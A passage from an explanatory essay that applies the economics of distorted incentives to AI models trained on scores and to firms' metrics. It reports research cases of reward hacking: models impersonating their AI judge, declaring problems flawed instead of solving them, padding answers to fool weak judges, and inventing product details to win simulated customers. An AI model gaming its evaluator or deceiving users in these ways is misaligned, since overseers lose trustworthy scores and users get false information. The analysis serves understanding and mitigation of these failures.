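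## Does the theory hold for AI systems tuned to a score?

A firm that wants to raise a metric can now train an AI system to do it, instead of paying its staff a bonus. Developers routinely train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to get a high score. As with a bonus scheme, the score covers only part of what matters.

In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question and each answer gets a score. The training program then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a fixed rule, such as whether the final number in a maths problem is right, or from another language model that judges the answers. It can also come from a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will like. Sometimes the score keeps rising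 while the answers get worse, because the model has learned habits that earn points but don't help the developer. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### What carries over from workers to models

In the 1991 theory's terms, the developer is the principal, the model is the agent and the training score is the measure. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) traces the idea to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who in 2019 treated the reward as an incomplete contract and attributed reward hacking to what the contract leaves out. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) describe a designer who instructs several copies of one model, each with its own reward and compute budget. The designer can reward only coarse features of an answer, much as an employer can base pay only on what it can measure.

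The parts of the theory about pay do not apply to AI models. A model earns no wage, has no better offer elsewhere and needs no compensation for an uncertain score. The risk premium therefore disappears, and it was the one-task theory's only reason for a weak bonus. Models also do not tire, and fatigue caused most of the harm from too strong a bonus in the earlier worked example. A developer still pays for computation, but has less reason than an employer to limit the strength of the incentive.

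Effort substitution carries over to AI systems, where "effort" means a share of a limited budget. An answer has limited length, the model can do only so much computation before giving it, and a model of a given size can learn only so much. Any length, computation or learning capacity used for attractive formatting is unavailable for checking facts. Some work still improves more than one quality, since careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

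The closest thing a model has to intrinsic motivation is the set of habits it learned, mostly from text that people wrote, before it was tuned to the score. Tuning can permanently erase these habits. A worker can take care again once a bonus ends, but a tuned model keeps its new habits after release, when nobody is scoring its answers.

### Wang and Huang's model

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) is the most direct application of the 1991 theory to AI. It argues that any AI system optimised against a limited evaluation will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation misses, regardless of the training method.

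They start from four assumptions, which they call axioms. An answer has several qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, the model responds to the evaluation, and its resources are limited. Spending effort *e*ᵢ on quality *i* produces *g*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ) of it, with each extra unit of effort adding less than the last. The developer values a unit of that quality at *w*ᵢ, and the score rewards it at *r*ᵢ. The model then divides its effort as if each quality had an effective weight of

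*λr*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ if the score covers it, and (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ if it does not.

The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the score influences the model's behaviour. Wang and Huang claim only that the model behaves as if it calculated such weights, not that it does so. They propose estimating *λ* by comparing the model's behaviour with and without evaluation.

Dividing the effective weight by *w*ᵢ gives what they call the distortion index, which is 1 − *λ* for every unscored quality and higher for every scored one. Their main proposition uses this gap to show that unscored qualities get less effort than in the developer's ideal division, so the developer gets less value than the same budget could produce. The model divides effort so that one more unit has the same weighted return on every quality. If an unscored quality got more than its ideal share, every other quality would have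 to as well, because its index is at least as high, and the total would exceed the budget.

Suppose a model's answers have two equally valuable qualities, layout and accuracy, and the score covers only layout, which it rewards at its true value. Each quality equals the square root of the share of effort spent on it, so an even split of effort maximises total value. If *λ* is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 on layout and 0.5 on accuracy. With square-root returns, effort divides in proportion to the squares of these weights, so 80 per cent goes to layout and 20 per cent to accuracy. Layout improves by about a quarter and accuracy falls by more than a third, which lowers total value by 5 per cent. If *λ* is 0.9, 99 per cent of effort goes to layout and total value falls by 23 per cent.

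Wang and Huang believe that the distortion index makes the theory more useful for AI than for workplaces, because a developer can calculate how much a reward model's score would change if an answer became longer or more flattering, while a firm can't inspect a supervisor's judgement. Comparing those changes with what experts say each quality is worth should reveal, before release, which qualities the model will overdo. For example, if the people who compared answers could not tell unwelcome but correct answers from pleasing but wrong ones, the index will show that the reward model overvalues pleasing the user.

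A scored quality can get too much effort even when its index is not above 1, contrary to one of their corollaries. In the example, the index for layout is exactly 1 when *λ* is 0.5, yet layout gets 80 per cent of the effort instead of 50. If the score rewarded layout at only 0.8 of its value, the index would be 0.9 and layout would still get 76 per cent. The corollary fails because effort withdrawn from accuracy must go to another quality. Comparing the index across equally valuable qualities does put them in the right order, but this requires a list of the qualities that matter, and the dangerous omissions are likely to be qualities nobody thought to list.

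### Would less training be better?

If *λ* is zero, Wang and Huang's model divides its effort exactly as the developer wants. Tuning to an incomplete score can then only do harm, so the best policy would be not to tune at all. Developers tune models because untuned ones are far from ideal, a problem this theory assumes does not exist.

Suppose instead that the untuned model also spends effort on a useless habit, such as padding its answers, and gives it the same weight as layout and accuracy. The table compares the loss of value in the two cases.

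| Influence of the score (*λ*) | Loss if the untuned model is ideal | Loss if it also pads its answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 23% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |

With the useless habit, moderate tuning helps. It halves the effort spent on accuracy, from a third of the budget to a sixth, but it cuts the padding by the same amount, and the better layout more than makes up for the lost accuracy. The best value of *λ* in this example is 0.5, and above 0.8 the developer would have done better not to tune the model.

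Wang and Huang's proposition still holds here. Accuracy gets less than its ideal share of effort, whatever *λ* is. But no available training method produces the ideal division of effort, and the developer has to choose between more tuning and less. As with the homeowner's fixed price, the case for weak incentives depends on how well the agent would behave without incentives.

### Do more tools make it worse?

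Wang and Huang make a stronger claim about AI agents, models that can use tools such as a web browser or a payment system. They argue that as an agent gains tools, the share of possible failures that developers check shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. Each tool can go wrong, and so can each pair of tools that work together. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give 55 things to evaluate, and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer with a budget for two checks per tool would cover 36 per cent of them with 10 tools and only 4 per cent with 100.

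This much follows from their assumptions. They then conclude that reward hacking gets worse "without bound", arguing that distortion rises as coverage falls. They cite their main proposition for this, but it shows only that some distortion exists at any given level of coverage.

The square-root example shows that the step can fail. Suppose there are many equally valuable qualities, the score covers some of them at their true value, and *λ* is 0.9. The developer loses 23 per cent of the possible value when the score covers half of the qualities, 42 per cent when it covers a tenth, 23 per cent when it covers a hundredth, and 4 per cent when it covers a thousandth. A score that covers a tiny share of the qualities can't draw much effort away from the rest, because the few scored qualities soon reach the point where more effort adds little.

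The claim holds if we also assume that the developer spreads the same total reward over fewer qualities as coverage shrinks, so that each is rewarded more strongly. With one quality in a hundred scored and *λ* at only 0.5, the loss is then 80 per cent. Whether agents with more tools behave worse therefore depends on how strongly their training rewards the few qualities it scores. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the unscored qualities each time. They have not run this experiment, which would settle the question better than a proof.

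They also reject a single overall grade for the whole task, because one number carries too little information about thousands of qualities. But a grade can reward every quality without describing each one. If the grade rose with each quality in proportion to its value, the agent in their model would divide its effort ideally, just as a share of the whole output gives Carroll's agent the right incentives. The difficulty is finding a judge that can recognise a good result.

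Models can also fool their judges. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, a model will put effort into making its work harder to judge. Small signs of this already exist. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on an AI judge's scores began inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and sometimes declared a problem flawed instead of solving it.

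### Stopping early and staying close

Developers can't lower a model's wage, but they can limit how far the score changes the model. One way is to stop training early. Another is to subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, in which training maximises the average of

score − *β* × KL(tuned model ‖ original model).

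KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's answer probabilities have moved from the original model's. A large *β* is equivalent to a weak bonus. Suppose the original model writes long and short answers equally often, and long ones score a point higher. Without a penalty, full training would make every answer long. With *β* at 1, about 73 per cent would be long, and with *β* at 10, about 52 per cent.

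Stopping training early makes sense because quality often rises and then falls, much as value does in the padding example. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that several methods of training on people's preferences performed best after using only 30 to 40 per cent of the data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned separate points for searching, for citing sources and for following a format. By step 1,000 of training its score was still high, but its rate of exactly correct answers on new questions had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. In a pattern that closely resembles the original multitask problem, it had learned to search a lot and to produce citations that looked well grounded, because it earned those points whether or not the answer was right.

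A developer has to know when quality has peaked to stop training at the right moment, and the score can't show this because it keeps rising. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that nobody can identify the best stopping point without correct answers to check against, and that training past it is harmful. Early stopping therefore requires at least an occasional check on the task the score leaves out, or some other warning sign. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop, and got better results than with a drift penalty.

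The drift penalty has a mixed record. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes training two small models on school maths problems. The score came either from a rule that checked the final answer and its format or from a weak AI judge, which saw the correct answer but was easy to confuse. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved.

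| Source of the score | Size of the model (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | Drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Weak AI judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Weak AI judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

The larger model trained on the weak judge's scores without a penalty ended up solving almost nothing. Ackermann and colleagues saw models in such runs fill their answers with brackets and formatting codes that misled the judge. The penalty prevented this collapse. The fixed rule left little to exploit, and under it the penalty lowered the smaller model's performance by 8 percentage points. The theory of distorted measures predicts this pattern, since a weak incentive is worthwhile only when the measure rewards the wrong things.

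Even a rule that checks answers correctly can shift effort between tasks. Ackermann and colleagues tracked a model over 1,000 training steps without a penalty, on harder maths problems where the score again came from a fixed rule. In the first 250 steps, the model improved on problems of every difficulty. After that, its success rate fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent on the hardest group and rose from 87.0 to 87.9 per cent on the easiest. Hard and easy problems earned the same reward, so nothing went unmeasured. The changes are small, but they suggest that a model drifts towards whatever earns points most easily.

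Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *ARMOR* that the penalty is useful in a narrower range. They took a maths model at its peak and continued training it with penalties of different strengths. Values of *β* up to 0.1, which is well above common practice, only delayed the decline. A value of 1 prevented the decline but also stopped the model from improving. The score in both training and testing was whether the answer was right, so the decline came from shortcuts that worked only on the training problems. The result is therefore evidence about the penalty, but not about neglected tasks.

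*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the drift penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage from a bad score but does not improve the score itself. It also notes that some recent large training runs have dropped the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report the same for tasks with rule-based scores, and their own results suggest the penalty helps least on those tasks.

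Other remedies seem to work better than weakening the incentive. In every row of the table above, Ackermann and colleagues got higher accuracy with a method that steers training towards solutions where a small change in the model barely changes the score. The method is based on the idea that tricks for fooling a judge tend to depend on narrow quirks. With this method and the weak judge, the larger model solved 67.8 per cent of problems.

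In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to make its evaluator approve wrong solutions, and its accuracy collapsed. Stopping training early would have avoided the collapse but left the weakness in place. When the evaluator had the correct answers for just 1 per cent of the questions, the collapse did not happen. The earlier worked example also led to the advice that employers should measure a little of what really matters.

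A better scoring method can also raise the peak quality a model reaches, which stopping training early can't do. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing with a reward model plus penalties that changed during training. Quality improved for much longer than with the reward model alone, and ended above the peak reached without the penalties.

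### Models that compete for customers, votes and likes

In all these experiments, the developer wanted good answers and used the score as an imperfect measure of them. A firm in a competitive market may want the score itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned models to win over customers, voters and social media readers, then checked how the models' honesty changed.

El and Zou used two open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. For the sales task, a model read a real Amazon product description and wrote two competing sales pitches. Another language model played twenty customers, with characters drawn from a collection of short biographies. Each customer commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the winning pitches. In a second version, called text feedback, the model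 also learned to predict the customers' comments. The election task used biographies of candidates for Congress, and the social media task used news articles. In all three tasks, El and Zou instructed the model to stay faithful to its source.

El and Zou then compared the tuned models with the untuned ones on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. A different AI model checked for misconduct. In the table, "misleading pitches" are those it classified as likely to be unfair or deceptive commercial practices, and "unsupported numbers" are figures that were not in the source.

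| Task and misconduct | Model | Training | Wins against untuned model | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misleading pitches | Qwen | Choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| | Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | Choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| | Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: unsupported numbers | Qwen | Choices only | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
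| | Qwen | Text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | Choices only | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| | Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: unsupported numbers | Qwen | Choices only | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | Choices only | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| | Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The tuned models won more often in every case, and misconduct usually rose. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which attracted more likes but contained fewer invented numbers. Populist language also became more common in the election speeches. For Qwen trained on choices only, for example, it rose from 26.7 to 30.0 per cent.

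These figures look more alarming as relative changes. In the abstract of their 2026 paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, El and Zou pair a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0 per cent is the relative increase in Llama's share of misleading pitches, which rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about three more in every thousand. The sales figure comes from a different version of Llama, which gained 6.3 points in sales and increased its misleading pitches by 5.7 per cent.

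The election figures in the abstract come from two different models. Llama gained 4.9 per cent in votes, while Qwen gained only 2.4 points and produced the rises of 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populism. The social media figures all come from one version of Qwen, which gained 7.5 per cent in engagement and produced 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

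Some of the increases are also too small to be sure of. El and Zou ran each check three times and averaged the results. For Llama with text feedback, the share of pitches found misleading was 2.54 per cent both before and after tuning in two of the three runs, so the whole increase comes from the third. Repeating the check doesn't show how much the result would vary if they trained the model again.

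"Disinformation" is a strong word for what the check detects. In one example, the source reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the tuned model wrote 80, which is a real error. But the check would also count a correct figure that the model had learned in training, and it would miss any false claim that didn't include a number.

To see whether the results depended on the audience, El and Zou repeated everything with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and where they lived. The tuned models won about as often as before. Misleading pitches and populist language increased again for both models, but misconduct fell in 7 of the 20 comparisons. The best evidence on sales comes from this audience. When Llama was tuned with text feedback, its share of misleading pitches rose from 2.4 to 3.6 per cent, with an increase in all three runs.

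Most of this misconduct is better described as harmful gaming of a distorted measure than as effort substitution. For example, one tuned model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. The model probably had the capacity to be honest, but the invented detail made the pitch more attractive, and the simulated customers couldn't check it.

### What does holding back cost?

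The untuned model can stand for a firm that holds back while its rival tunes. With Llama, such a firm would win about 44 of every 100 customers instead of 50, losing roughly an eighth of its sales. With Qwen, it would lose almost nothing. If both firms tuned, they would split the customers evenly again, with slightly more misleading advertising than before. El and Zou needed only an hour or two on a single high-end chip to tune a model, so a rival could do the same very cheaply.

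The gain is not confined to simulated customers. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by the untuned Llama and one by the version with text feedback. People preferred the tuned model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, very close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. (The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks.)

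But a firm could hold back in a narrower way, by tuning its model without letting it mislead anyone. We can't tell from the win rates how much the firm would lose by doing this, because the untuned model also lacks the honest improvements that come from tuning. For Llama's sales pitches, we can put a rough upper limit on the loss in win rate. Tuning with text feedback raised the share of misleading pitches by only about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win, these pitches would account for only 0.3 points of a gain of almost 6. The rest must come from better writing or from exaggeration too mild for the check to detect, such as a vague mention of "high-quality materials".

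By the same calculation, a firm using Qwen for social media could lose more by filtering out unsupported numbers. The text-feedback version added such numbers to a further 3.1 per cent of its posts and gained 7.5 points, so they could account for up to two-fifths of the gain. In Qwen's sales pitches, misleading claims rose by more than half in the version trained on choices only, but sales did not increase. A firm that filtered out those claims would probably lose no sales.

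A direct test would add a third model, tuned for sales but with a check during training that penalised misleading claims, and measure how many customers it lost to the unrestricted model. El and Zou propose this kind of training as future work. The test would also need customers who receive the product. In the experiment, the customers chose once and never found out whether the watch case was silicone, so the measured gain leaves out any business the firm would lose later.

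## Can a firm hold back on a metric when its rivals do not?

A firm can hold back on its own if matching its rivals would cost it more than it would gain. Both amounts depend heavily on who can see the metric and who pays for the neglected work.

### Keeping good staff on a weaker bonus

Suppose one firm in the Bonus Culture example keeps its bonus rate at the efficient 0.5 while its rivals set a rate of 0.77 for talented workers. To keep a talented worker, the firm has to offer her a salary of about $80,300, compared with $48,000 at its rivals, which leaves her as well off as she would be elsewhere. Because she divides her effort more sensibly, the firm earns about $4,700 a year on her, while its rivals earn nothing on their talented workers.

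Less talented workers also want this job, and the firm loses about 5,300 dollars a year on each one it hires. It breaks even if about 53 per cent of the people it hires on these terms are talented, but only 30 per cent of the whole labour market is. A firm can therefore profitably offer a weak bonus if it is good at recognising talent, perhaps because it promotes people whose work it has watched for years, but not if it mostly recruits strangers. Rivals that notice whom it promotes may bid for the same people, but they can then do so through salaries.

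### Targets for employees' own use of AI

A firm should find it easiest to hold back on a metric that nobody outside the firm sees. By 2026 many firms had such a metric for how much their employees used AI tools. Firms often count this use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and "tokenmaxxing" came to mean using more tokens to look productive. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, reported that developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce were deliberately wasting tokens to raise their figures. An engineer at Meta had built a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by use.

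Amazon had a similar leaderboard, called Kirorank. Some employees set AI agents to do pointless tasks to climb it, using computing capacity that Amazon paid for. Fortune (2026) described the practice on 12 May, and Amazon closed the leaderboard the same month. The company said the leaderboard had succeeded in encouraging people to use AI. Several employees told 404 Media that they suspected the real reasons were cheating and expense. One admitted to cheating after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

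Amazon still measures AI use, according to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026). It wants more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week, and it now tracks how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. In a memo on 27 October, Amazon called token counts and similar measures "deeply flawed" but defended using them with care because they had correlated well with results.

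That correlation is weaker support than it sounds. Engineers may use more AI because they have more useful work to do, and the correlation can disappear once they expect managers to judge them by their AI use. Amazon's advice to managers is more useful. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that managers should check whether the heaviest users are delivering more, which should reveal padded usage.

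Other firms changed course because of the cost. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding by April and now limits each employee to 1,500 dollars a month per tool, according to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*. LeadDev reported that Uber's technology chief had concluded that maximising tokens raised costs without necessarily making developers more productive. The software company Box is the only one of these firms that can claim to have held back beforehand. Its chief executive, Aaron Levie, told reporters that Box had never had leaderboards, but he said this after they had gone out of fashion.

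The firms reversed course within months. They were paying for the waste, and no customer chose them for their token counts. In the two-firm example, pushing up such a metric would win no market share, so holding back would be worthwhile even if neglecting unmeasured work did only slight harm.

### What happened when a firm halved its target

A firm might still fear that a softer target will slow useful work. Gong, Hou and colleagues tested this at a large Chinese medical-device company in *When Less Is More* (2026). In March 2025 the company gave its office and sales staff an AI assistant that could search its technical documents and customer records. Only 14.8 per cent tried it in the first month. The company then required about 5,000 employees to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month, and fined those who repeatedly fell short about 2 per cent of their monthly pay.

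By the end of June, 59 per cent had tried the assistant, so the target did get people to start using it. But 95 per cent of those who used it in a given month sent 220 queries or fewer, and 12 per cent sent exactly 200. Queries clustered in the last days of the month. Almost a third of all queries either repeated an earlier one word for word or had nothing to do with work.

In July, headquarters cut the target to 100 in a memo that some branches treated as an order and others as a suggestion. Nineteen branches switched at once, others followed later, and 15 still enforced the old target in December. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees under the two targets in the same month.

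The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month, or 30 per cent. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for nine-tenths of the fall. Useful queries fell by fewer than three, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and the number of queries with the top relevance score rose. The sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7 per cent.

Saved time alone hardly explains the sales figure. Even at three minutes a query, 29 queries take less than an hour and a half, under 1 per cent of a working month. The rush to fill the quota may have come just when salespeople needed to close deals, but Gong and colleagues could not separate the possible causes. They had sales data from only eight branches, and the margin of error runs from about 1 to 14 per cent. The company seems to have lost nothing by softening its target. No branch dropped the target altogether, so the study can't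 show whether that would have been better still.

Headquarters acted because branches complained that 200 queries took too long. It had not looked at what people were asking. Employees had felt the burden by then, but nobody had measured any harm.

### Wells Fargo and Klarna

Wells Fargo had a stronger reason to continue. It regularly told investors how many products it sold to each household, so they would have seen any fall. In December 2013 the *Los Angeles Times* described the pressure on branch staff and the accounts they opened without customers' permission, but the bank kept its sales goals for almost three more years. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million to settle with federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles over roughly two million accounts that customers might not have authorised. Within a week it announced that it would end product sales goals for its retail bankers,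 and it did so on 1 October.

The bank knew about such practices and had dismissed about 5,300 people for them over the previous five years. But it had treated the cases as individual misconduct and kept the goals that gave employees a reason to offend.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, as much work as 700 full-time agents. Customers got answers in under two minutes instead of eleven. The assistant's satisfaction scores matched those of human agents, and repeat enquiries had fallen by a quarter. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

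Klarna published measures of quality as well as speed, and they had looked fine. But satisfaction scores come from customers who choose to answer, and an average can hide a few people whose complicated problems are never resolved.

Both firms changed course only after the damage was plain to them, and neither waited for its rivals to go first. But restraint probably comes late less often than company cases suggest, because a bank that never set aggressive sales goals has no scandal for newspapers to report.

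### Cheaper tuning and faster rivals

Some firms hold back from a metric because pursuing it would cost more than they would gain. In the two-firm example with a delayed cost of 10, a firm gains 2.5 by switching to the metric. It will hold back if it must also spend 4 on retraining its staff, but it will switch if it can tune an AI system for almost nothing, as El and Zou did.

Speed has a less obvious effect, because rivals can respond sooner too. Suppose the two firms each hold back for as long as the other does, and each earns 50 a year while they do. A firm that stops holding back earns 52.5 a year until its rival follows, and then both earn 45. If the firm discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year, stopping is more profitable only if the rival takes more than eleven years to respond.

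The calculation that makes restraint look easy assumes that a firm can tell when its rival has switched. A firm can see a competitor's prices, but it may never learn how the competitor tuned its chatbot. And if one firm among fifty switches, it takes so little from each of the others that none of them notices or has much reason to retaliate.

### Can people afford to check the work?

Many neglected qualities go unmeasured only because checking them is too expensive. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI will make this problem worse. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows. The cost of checking the result is

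*wt* / *S*,

where *w* is the wage of the person who checks, *t* is the time before a mistake comes to light and *S* is that person's experience. A programmer learns within seconds that a program won't run, but an investor may need years to learn that a company was a bad bet.

Firms automate a task when a machine can do it for less than a human wage, and people check the work only if they can afford to. Suppose they can afford to check half of all tasks, spread evenly between those that are easy to automate and those that are hard. When AI can take over 40 per cent of tasks, 20 per cent of all tasks are automated and unchecked. When it can take over 80 per cent, that share doubles to 40 per cent, even though checking costs the same.

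Checking may become more expensive too. People gain the experience they need for checking by doing routine work, which firms automate first. In the model, if people get half as much practice and nothing replaces it, their experience eventually halves and the cost of checking doubles. Competition could make this worse, since a firm that pays to train juniors may lose them to a rival that doesn't.

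The conclusion that the gap must widen depends on two debatable assumptions. The first is that checking is expensive when the outcome takes a long time to appear. Catalini and colleagues reason that somebody is responsible for the outcome in the meantime, which is often true, but a hospital can find out whether an artificial hip lasted ten years without paying anyone to watch it. The second is that reliable checking will continue to depend on scarce human experts.

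The study of the medical-device company is a good counterexample to the second. The company had been counting queries, although the same log also contained their text. Gong and colleagues had a language model sort all of the queries, about four million, by whether they concerned work. At ten seconds per query, this would have taken a person more than six years of full-time work. On a random sample of 1,000 queries, the model's labels agreed closely with the majority view of three human readers.

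Catalini and colleagues would warn that a firm can trust such checks too much, because an AI judge may have the same blind spots as the AI it judges. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and a second model catches nine in ten. If the two models err independently, 10 mistakes remain. If half of the mistakes are of a kind the second model never notices, and it catches nine in ten of the rest, 55 remain, yet in either case the firm can report that it checked every answer.

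The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the answers that passed. This takes far less work than checking them all, and it would soon show whether 10 or 55 mistakes remain. It works only where people can recognise a mistake. If advice takes years to have an effect, a sample reviewed today may look perfect even though some of the advice is bad.

Cheaper checking helps a firm manage its own staff and systems, but it protects the firm from rivals only if customers believe the results. Catalini and colleagues expect buyers to pay more for work that comes with credible proof of how it was made and checked. Without such proof, buyers can't tell careful firms from reckless ones, so cheap, unchecked products displace better ones.

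### Liability

The law can deter neglect even when customers never find out about it. In the two-firm example, a firm gains 2.5 by switching to the metric, so an expected penalty of more than that is enough to stop it. If regulators catch only one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 25, which is half of what the firm earns in a year.

Catalini and colleagues similarly argue that a firm that bears only part of the harm from its mistakes will check too little. If the cost of each extra unit of checking rises at a steady rate, and each unit prevents the same amount of harm, a firm that bears a tenth of the harm will do a tenth of the checking it should. They expect firms to keep employing human experts where failures are expensive, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and to do without them where the harm is spread thinly.

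But full liability would not solve the whole problem, because some of the value of checking goes to other firms. They can copy the methods and learn from the failures that checking uncovers. A firm that pays only for its own mistakes has no reason to consider that benefit when it decides how much to check.

Liability can work inside a firm, as it did with the American windscreen fitters, who paid for their own mistakes. The evidence from competing firms is less encouraging. New York could fine garages and suspend their licences, but they still passed cars that should have failed. Wells Fargo's 2016 settlement was less than 1 per cent of its profit for the previous year. The Federal Reserve penalised the bank much more heavily by limiting its growth from 2018 to 2025, but few bankers could have predicted that when setting sales goals.

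### Market power, patient owners and protected managers

A firm with few rivals can ignore a metric without losing many customers. Evidence from English hospitals in the 1990s supports this, since heart-attack deaths were higher where competition was stronger. But the pattern reversed once the government fixed prices, which is the best evidence against it. Market power lets a firm look after unmeasured work but gives it no particular reason to do so. Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in America, could easily have done so but still pushed its staff to meet sales targets.

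Patient owners have a reason to hold back if neglect eventually reduces the firm's profits. Suppose neglect costs a firm 20 per unit, but only after five years. Owners who discount the future at 5 per cent a year value this cost at about 15.7 today, just above the threshold of 15 at which a firm in the two-firm example holds back. Owners who discount at 20 per cent value it at about 8, so they switch to the metric.

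Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared American companies listed on the stock market with similar private ones. The listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. This fits the idea that closely held firms can wait longer for returns. But investment is measured in company accounts, so the study doesn't show whether private firms also take more care over unmeasured work.

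Protecting managers from hostile takeovers is one way to shield a listed company from short-term pressure, but the evidence that it produces the same patience is poor. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied American state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Where managers had this protection, wages rose, firms closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. Protected managers seem to have used their freedom to avoid difficult decisions. Some unmeasured work may also have improved, but not enough to make up for the lost profit during the years studied.

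### Capping everyone's bonus

If no firm can hold back alone, a rule that binds them all might help. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit pay or how hard they compete, so the state usually has to impose such a rule.

Bénabou and Tirole showed that a cap on bonuses can remove the whole distortion in their model. Without a cap, firms could not keep all workers on one contract with a bonus rate of 0.5 and a salary of $78,000, because a rival could lure away the talented ones with a rate of 0.6. A cap at 0.5 makes that offer illegal. A rival could still offer a lower bonus rate and a higher salary, but this would attract mainly the less talented workers, on whom it would lose money. The shared contract therefore lasts, and firms compete through salaries.

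The cap fails if firms have another way to attract talented people. Bénabou and Tirole's examples include letting staff sit on other companies' boards, letting doctors run a private practice and making it easier to leave without repaying a bonus. Suppose a perk costs the firm one dollar and is worth 50 cents to a talented worker but only 25 cents to a less talented one. Without a cap, firms would not offer the perk, because a higher bonus is a less wasteful way to tell the two apart. Under the cap, each talented worker gets a salary of about 71,700 dollars and perks that cost the firm 13,300 dollars but are worth half that to the worker.

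| | No cap | Cap at 0.5, no useful perk | Cap at 0.5, with the perk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talented workers' bonus rate | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Value of the job to a talented worker | $132,000 | $129,700 | $130,000 |
| Value of the job to a less talented worker | $116,700 | $119,700 | $116,700 |
| Surplus lost, averaged over all workers | $1,400 | $0 | $2,000 |

With the perk available, the cap helps nobody and leaves talented workers worse off. Firms turn to perks when the waste is small compared with the difference in how much the two groups value them. They are also more likely to use perks when talented workers are rare, because under a shared contract each talented worker would subsidise many others.

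In the example, even the successful cap leaves each talented worker about 2,300 dollars worse off. Bénabou and Tirole describe the cap as a gain for both groups of workers, but that cannot be true if the outcome without a cap is stable, as they assume. If everyone preferred the shared contract, a firm could have offered it profitably without any law. Total surplus still rises, because the less talented workers gain more than the talented ones lose.

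The regulator also has to set the cap at the right level. In the example, a cap below about 0.35 is worse than no cap because it weakens everyone's incentive to do the measured work.

### What happened to bankers' pay

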